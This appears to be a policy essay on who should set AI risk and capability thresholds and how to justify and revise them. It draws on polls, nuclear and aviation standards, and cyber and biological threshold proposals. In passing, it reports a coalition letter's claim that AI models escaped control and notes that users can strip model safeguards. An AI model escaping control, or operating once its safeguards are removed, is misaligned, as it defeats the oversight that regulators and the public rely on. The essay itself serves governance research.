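Polls show strong support for government power over AI. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) describes a survey in which 80 per cent of American adults supported letting the federal government block a system that posed a risk, and 89 per cent wanted independent review of the most powerful systems before release. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an Associated Press-NORC poll in which about eight in ten respondents considered it extremely or very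 important for the government to keep AI under human control.

Americans are less confident that the government will do the job well. Two-thirds told CBS News that government policy would probably or certainly fail to ensure that AI is used appropriately (*Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*, 2026). In September, people told CBS News that companies and government should manage AI together, and they tended to doubt that companies would act responsibly on their own.

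Poll results on who should govern AI depend heavily on the question asked. When Future of Life Institute (2025) asked who should determine the development of advanced AI, technology companies came fourth, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations. Fathom (2025), a nonprofit that promotes new approaches to AI governance, asked whom people trusted to govern AI well. Half of respondents trusted technology companies, compared with 35 per cent for the federal government and 56 per cent for independent experts. Both organisations have their own views on AI policy. In May 2026, Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reported that 54 per cent of voters gave the technology industry a great deal of responsibility and 51 per cent gave the federal government the same, a gap within the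 poll's margin of error.

These poll results don't establish who should write a capability threshold, because people can want the government to make the final decision and still want company experts to prepare the draft. The support for independent experts is more useful, because it suggests an alternative to choosing between officials who don't know enough and companies that aren't independent enough. Polls also measure whether people accept an authority, while legitimacy depends on whether they have good reason to accept it.

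### Agreement that governments should decide

On 16 September 2026, twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to the leaders of the Senate to ask for a federal law that gives "the government, not AI companies" the power to set binding safety standards (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They also asked for mandatory independent audits and for states to keep the right to add stricter rules. The signatories range from Consumer Reports and Public Citizen to the Institute for Family Studies.

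Encode and the Secure AI Project, which sponsored SB 53, also signed the letter, as did Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act. Both laws let companies set the capability thresholds. These sponsors may have accepted that arrangement as the most they could get at the time, or the summer's incidents may have changed their minds. The letter cites those incidents and says companies have not been fully transparent about models that escaped control.

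OpenAI and Anthropic use similar language about who should decide. OpenAI's blueprint, as Khan reproduces it, says that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules. Anthropic writes that AI "should not be governed by the industry alone" and that elected governments should shape its rules and norms. Because both statements include the word "alone", they still allow companies to keep a large role.

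Khan replies to OpenAI that governments need to be able to develop policy themselves. She writes that merely ratifying companies' proposals would not meet the spirit of a democratic process. In its letter, the coalition asks for government-set standards and independent audits, but does not explain how officials should learn enough to set those standards. Congress could meet the coalition's central demand by giving an agency power over capability thresholds, even if the agency then copied them from a company's framework without checking the evidence behind them.

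## How a threshold can be justified and revised

An agency that wanted to do more than copy a company's threshold would need its own reasons for drawing the line in a particular place. A complete justification has four parts:

1. the harm that the threshold should prevent
2. how likely that harm is on either side of the line
3. what prevention costs, including the benefits people lose when a safeguard delays or restricts a model
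4. a reason to think that the quantity the rule measures, such as training compute or a test score, rises and falls with the harm

California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion describe a harm but not its probability. Regulators can measure compute against a threshold of 10^26 operations, but they can't tell from that number which harm the threshold should prevent.

### Tolerable risk in nuclear power and aviation

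British nuclear regulators state a probability as well as a harm. They call a risk of death "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), which takes the figures from a 2020 document by the Office for Nuclear Regulation. Between those limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of any further measure would be grossly disproportionate to the safety it would bring.

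Aviation regulators sort failures by severity and set a maximum frequency for each class. For a failure likely to destroy the aircraft, the limit is about one in a billion flight hours. If a fleet flies 10 million hours a year, any one failure of this kind should occur less than once a century. The limit for a failure that only makes the crew's work much harder is 10,000 times as high.

AI developers mostly use capability thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies on whether they express their risk tolerance in numbers and whether they consulted the public or regulators about it. At least one company scored zero on both.

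### What a harm threshold misses without a probability

Suppose a developer is certain that one of its models will contribute to an incident that kills 40 people and injures nobody else. A second model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to an incident that kills 60. The expected numbers of deaths are

first model: 1 × 40 = 40

second model: 0.0001 × 60 = 0.006

By this measure, the first model is more than 6,000 times as dangerous, but it falls below California's line of 50 people. The second may fall above it, depending on what "material" means. A court might dismiss a 1 in 10,000 chance as too small to affect a careful developer's decision, or decide that any chance of killing 60 people is material, however small.

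A law that included a probability would rank the two models correctly. Under a limit of 0.01 expected deaths per model per year, the tolerable yearly chance of an incident would be 1 in 5,000 if it killed 50 people and 1 in 100,000 if it killed 1,000. The first model's expected deaths would be 4,000 times the limit, while the second model would pass. Legislators might reasonably be stricter than this about the largest disasters, because a society may never recover from them.

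A limit on each model's risk would still not control the total risk. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) points out that society accepts the risk from all companies collectively. If 200 models each had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster each year, the annual chance of at least one disaster would be about 2 per cent. A government could set a limit for the whole industry and divide it among developers, which no single company can do.

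### Proposals for setting the level of risk

In 2024, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed a compromise in which companies first state how much risk is too much, for example by limiting how far a model may raise the chance that criminals cause a given amount of damage. Companies would then use that risk limit to choose capability thresholds, and base most decisions on those thresholds because they are easier to test. The researchers also urged governments to explore setting the risk limit themselves, since regulators ultimately have the best claim to decide it.

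A year later, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* asked governments to set acceptable levels of harm and developers to show that their models stay within them. The paper, from the University of California, Berkeley, argued that industry should not set the levels alone because tolerance for risk varies widely between institutions and countries. For example, damage that a rich country could afford to repair might be catastrophic in a poorer one.

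The Berkeley researchers also recommended a margin of safety. For a model whose weights the developer plans to publish, they suggested a threshold perhaps halfway to human expert level, since nobody can recall the weights afterwards. They wanted some thresholds to apply regardless of a model's safeguards, because users can often get around safeguards or remove them with further training.

The 2025 laboratory trial with novices estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. If the law set the limit at a doubling, the central estimate would be below the limit but the upper end of the range would be above it. Based on their advice on uncertainty, the Berkeley researchers would treat this overlap as a reason to run a larger study.

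In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue that companies' cyber thresholds usually lack a specific threat model and that governments' are vague. They propose using Bayesian networks, which link the factors behind a risk and give each a probability that depends on the others. For email fraud, a network might connect a model's skill at writing convincing messages to the share of recipients who respond and the money they lose. When new evidence changes the estimate for one factor, the calculation updates the rest. They offer this as a method for companies and regulators, and don't propose a definitive threshold.

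*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes common minimum thresholds for all developers, while still allowing companies to set stricter ones. The lowest cyber threshold uses a simulated attack on a corporate network that takes 32 steps. A developer would have to add safeguards once its model could complete the whole attack using at most 100 million tokens. None of the earlier models listed in the paper had done so, but in April 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10, so the common threshold would have covered both. OpenAI rated its model High under its own policy and added safeguards, whereas Anthropic's scaling policy had no cyber threshold.

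The proposal has a statistical flaw. Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, so that one lucky attempt can't decide the result. But with the type of interval they chose, a single success is always enough to meet this requirement. A model that succeeds 1 per cent of the time would have about a 10 per cent chance of crossing the threshold in 10 attempts and a 63 per cent chance in 100. The number of attempts is therefore part of the threshold, and they rightly want testers to fix that number in advance.

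Anterola and colleagues also estimate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in cyber damage. To bring this down to $1 billion, a developer would have to cut exposure to misuse to about 1.5 per cent of its level under public access. They chose many of the inputs themselves as illustrations, and they acknowledge that their total is a yearly sum of mostly small attacks, while California's $1 billion threshold applies to a single incident.

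They say they would keep their threshold even if the dollar estimates changed, because the first complete attack marks a real change in ability. Such a change is a good reason to look more closely at a model, but it doesn't show that the harm becomes unacceptable at that point.

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues conclude that the evidence is too weak to support a numerical threshold. An attacker has to complete several stages, and most existing tests cover the earlier ones, where lack of information is the main obstacle. If an attacker has a 20 per cent chance of completing each of five stages, the chance of completing all five is 0.2^5, or 0.032 per cent. A model that made the first stage certain would raise this to only 0.16 per cent, so a perfect score on a test of that stage would be weak evidence of the overall danger. This calculation can also underestimate the risk, because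 an attacker may have several ways to complete a stage.

A threshold shared by all AI companies would need a public body that could compel audits and punish violations, and no such body exists for a shared standard. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would give the government final authority over the standards. Developers could contribute expertise, and officials would check compliance themselves until they could approve competent private assessors.

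*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) focuses on the value judgment and calls for public deliberation on acceptable failure rates. Standards bodies such as ISO would then turn the agreed rates into technical rules. The paper reports that no major jurisdiction has yet held such a deliberation.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggested in 2026 that outside assessors estimate each company's risk and that the government cap it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes the group's worked example, in which this arrangement cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 per cent. These figures are scenario assumptions, not measurements, but they show that a cap can greatly reduce a risk and still leave it far above what a nuclear regulator would accept.

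### Can anyone estimate the probabilities?

The main objection is that nobody knows the probabilities. There is no long record of AI catastrophes, and both models and attackers keep changing. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) adds that an AI system has no components that engineers can evaluate independently. In a reactor, by contrast, engineers can estimate how often each pump and valve fails and combine the rates.

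*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that some participants in a discussion around the AI Action Summit in Paris said the nuclear industry was also new when people first discussed thresholds for it. This is a good argument for starting work on thresholds early, but it isn't evidence that today's estimates are accurate.

Researchers have at least shown that they can produce estimates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) first uses threat data and past cases to estimate the risk when attackers make little or no use of AI. For one type of attack, nine cybersecurity experts then estimated how much AI would change each factor in that risk, giving a range for every answer. The researchers ran simulations that drew values from those ranges to produce a spread of possible outcomes rather than one falsely precise number. Nine people are a small panel,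 though, and the simulations can't correct a mistake that all nine share.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed a larger panel of 272 experts. They judged that, if current practice continued, 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030, such as over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Even with practical safeguards, they put five risks above 10 per cent. A 10 per cent chance over that period is roughly 2 per cent a year, about 200 times the British limit for a nuclear plant. The comparison is loose, because the survey covered AI worldwide and counted purely financial disasters. The five risks also included inequality and unemployment, which no capability test would measure.

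Such probability estimates are too weak to support a licensing system like aviation's. But even without a stated probability, an official who decides that a risk is not "material" has made a rough guess about how likely it is, and others can only challenge that guess if the official writes it down.

A rough estimate can also be good enough when every value in its range supports the same decision. Anterola and colleagues varied their figure for yearly cybercrime damage from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Their estimate for unrestricted public access to the most capable models exceeded their $1 billion reference point across that whole range. Whether the estimate for access limited to vetted users exceeded it depended on the damage figure. A regulator could restrict public access on this evidence and ask for better data on vetted users, though it should first vary the other assumptions. A judge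 deciding whether to halt a model should be more cautious, because either side could choose assumptions that produce the answer it wants.

### Ways to build in revision

Even a well-justified threshold will need changing as evidence and technology change. Legislators can combine several designs.

| Design | What it protects against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Broad term in the statute, details from an agency | Numbers that outlast the technology | Unelected officials make important choices, which companies can challenge in court |
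| Scheduled review | Neglect | Staff time, and the agency may miss its deadline |
| Expiry date | A legislature that never returns to the subject | Protection may lapse |
| Independent re-derivation | An error or a company's interest hidden in a borrowed number | Delay, and the need for company data |
| Published provenance | A number that gains authority only because others repeat it | Negotiators may speak less freely or avoid written records |
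| Public comment | Harms and mistakes that insiders overlook | Well-funded groups may dominate |

The Clean Air Act, the main American law on air pollution, combines a broad term with scheduled review. Congress required air quality standards that protect public health with an adequate margin of safety, and left the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to choose the concentrations. The agency must review each standard every five years with advice from an independent scientific committee. In 2015 it lowered the limit for ozone from 75 to 70 parts per billion. But it has missed many review deadlines, and campaign groups have had to sue to get reviews finished.

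*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* recommends considering the same split between statute and agency. A statute takes more effort to pass but has more democratic legitimacy, while an agency has more expertise and can act faster. The Supreme Court made this split riskier in 2024, when it stopped judges from deferring to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, so Congress would be wise to say explicitly that the agency may define "frontier model".

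Under California's SB 1047, if the responsible agency had not adopted a new compute threshold by 1 January 2027, the original would have stayed in force until it did. This would have prevented a gap in the law, but the original threshold could have lasted for decades, as OSHA's chemical limits did.

An expiry date puts pressure on legislators instead. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress agreed to share insurers' losses from terrorism, but only for a few years at a time. It had to renew the programme in 2005, 2007, 2015 and 2019, and the renewals gave it a chance to reconsider how large the losses must be before the government pays. That threshold rose from $50 million in 2006 to $200 million in 2020. The programme lapsed for almost two weeks in January 2015 because Congress renewed it late. An AI law could avoid such a gap by letting only the number expire. For instance, California's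 casualty figure could fall from 50 to 10 unless the legislature voted for a different number. Companies would then have a reason to want a vote.

Independent re-derivation means working out a borrowed number again from the evidence. Roach and Rappaport did something close to this for chemical limits, but by then many of the limits had been law for almost two decades. Legislators could instead require people with no ties to the company to check a number before it is adopted. The reviewers would have to be free to report, as Anterola and colleagues did for biology, that the evidence doesn't yet support any number.

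The Clean Air Act also offers a model for publishing where a threshold came from. The EPA must keep a public file containing the data behind a proposed standard, the drafts it sent for White House review, and other agencies' written comments. A similar file for SB 53 might show who suggested the threshold of 50 people and why. By contrast, the experts who worked on the EU's code are generally not allowed to discuss its drafting in detail until 2030.

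There is already a small example of public comment on AI thresholds. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Hung, Trager and Perset, 2025) reports on a public consultation held from August to October 2024, alongside a survey that asked 166 experts about 98 statements. A regulator could also ask the public what risk they would tolerate. Few people can judge a test score, but many could say whether they would accept a 1 in 5,000 yearly chance of 50 deaths in return for earlier access to a useful model.

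### Speed, stability and pressure to raise the line

A five-year review would be far too slow for capability tests. In the results that Anterola and colleagues compiled, the best score on the simulated network attack rose from 0 out of 10 in February 2026 to 6 out of 10 in April. But developers plan training runs and safeguards months ahead and can't prepare for a threshold that changes every few weeks. Frequent changes also make it harder for outsiders to notice when a change weakens the rule.

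It would help to separate the parts of a threshold that change at different speeds. Legislators could decide how much harm is tolerable and at what probability, which is mainly a value judgment and doesn't go out of date with each new model. An agency could revise the tests and scores that indicate when a model exceeds that level. In an emergency, the agency could lower a score immediately, but the change would expire after six months unless the agency confirmed it after public comment.

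Any threshold that officials can revise will attract lobbying from companies that would escape the rules if it were higher. After the 2008 crisis, for example, the US Congress required stricter supervision of banks with at least $50 billion in assets. The chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank urged a Senate committee to raise that figure in 2015, and in 2018 Congress raised it to $250 billion, while letting regulators apply the stricter supervision to banks above $100 billion. The bank failed in March 2023 with about $200 billion in assets. In its review, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers but also found that weaker standards after 2018 had made supervision less effective. Nobody can be sure that the old rules would have saved the bank. The $50 billion figure was in a statute, so leaving a number to legislators doesn't prevent lobbying either.

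A threshold can also weaken without any change to its wording if companies use rival models as the baseline for assessing risk, a practice that GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* criticises. A regulator could fix the baseline and require a public reason for any change to it.

The best defence against lobbying is probably to make a threshold harder to raise than to lower. The law could require an agency to publish new evidence, obtain an independent check and wait several months before an increase took effect. The FRONTIER Act does the reverse for its compute and financial thresholds, which the responsible official could raise but not lower. Making increases harder also has drawbacks. Harmless models would stay under the rules for longer, and officials might hesitate to lower a threshold, knowing a mistake would be slow to undo.
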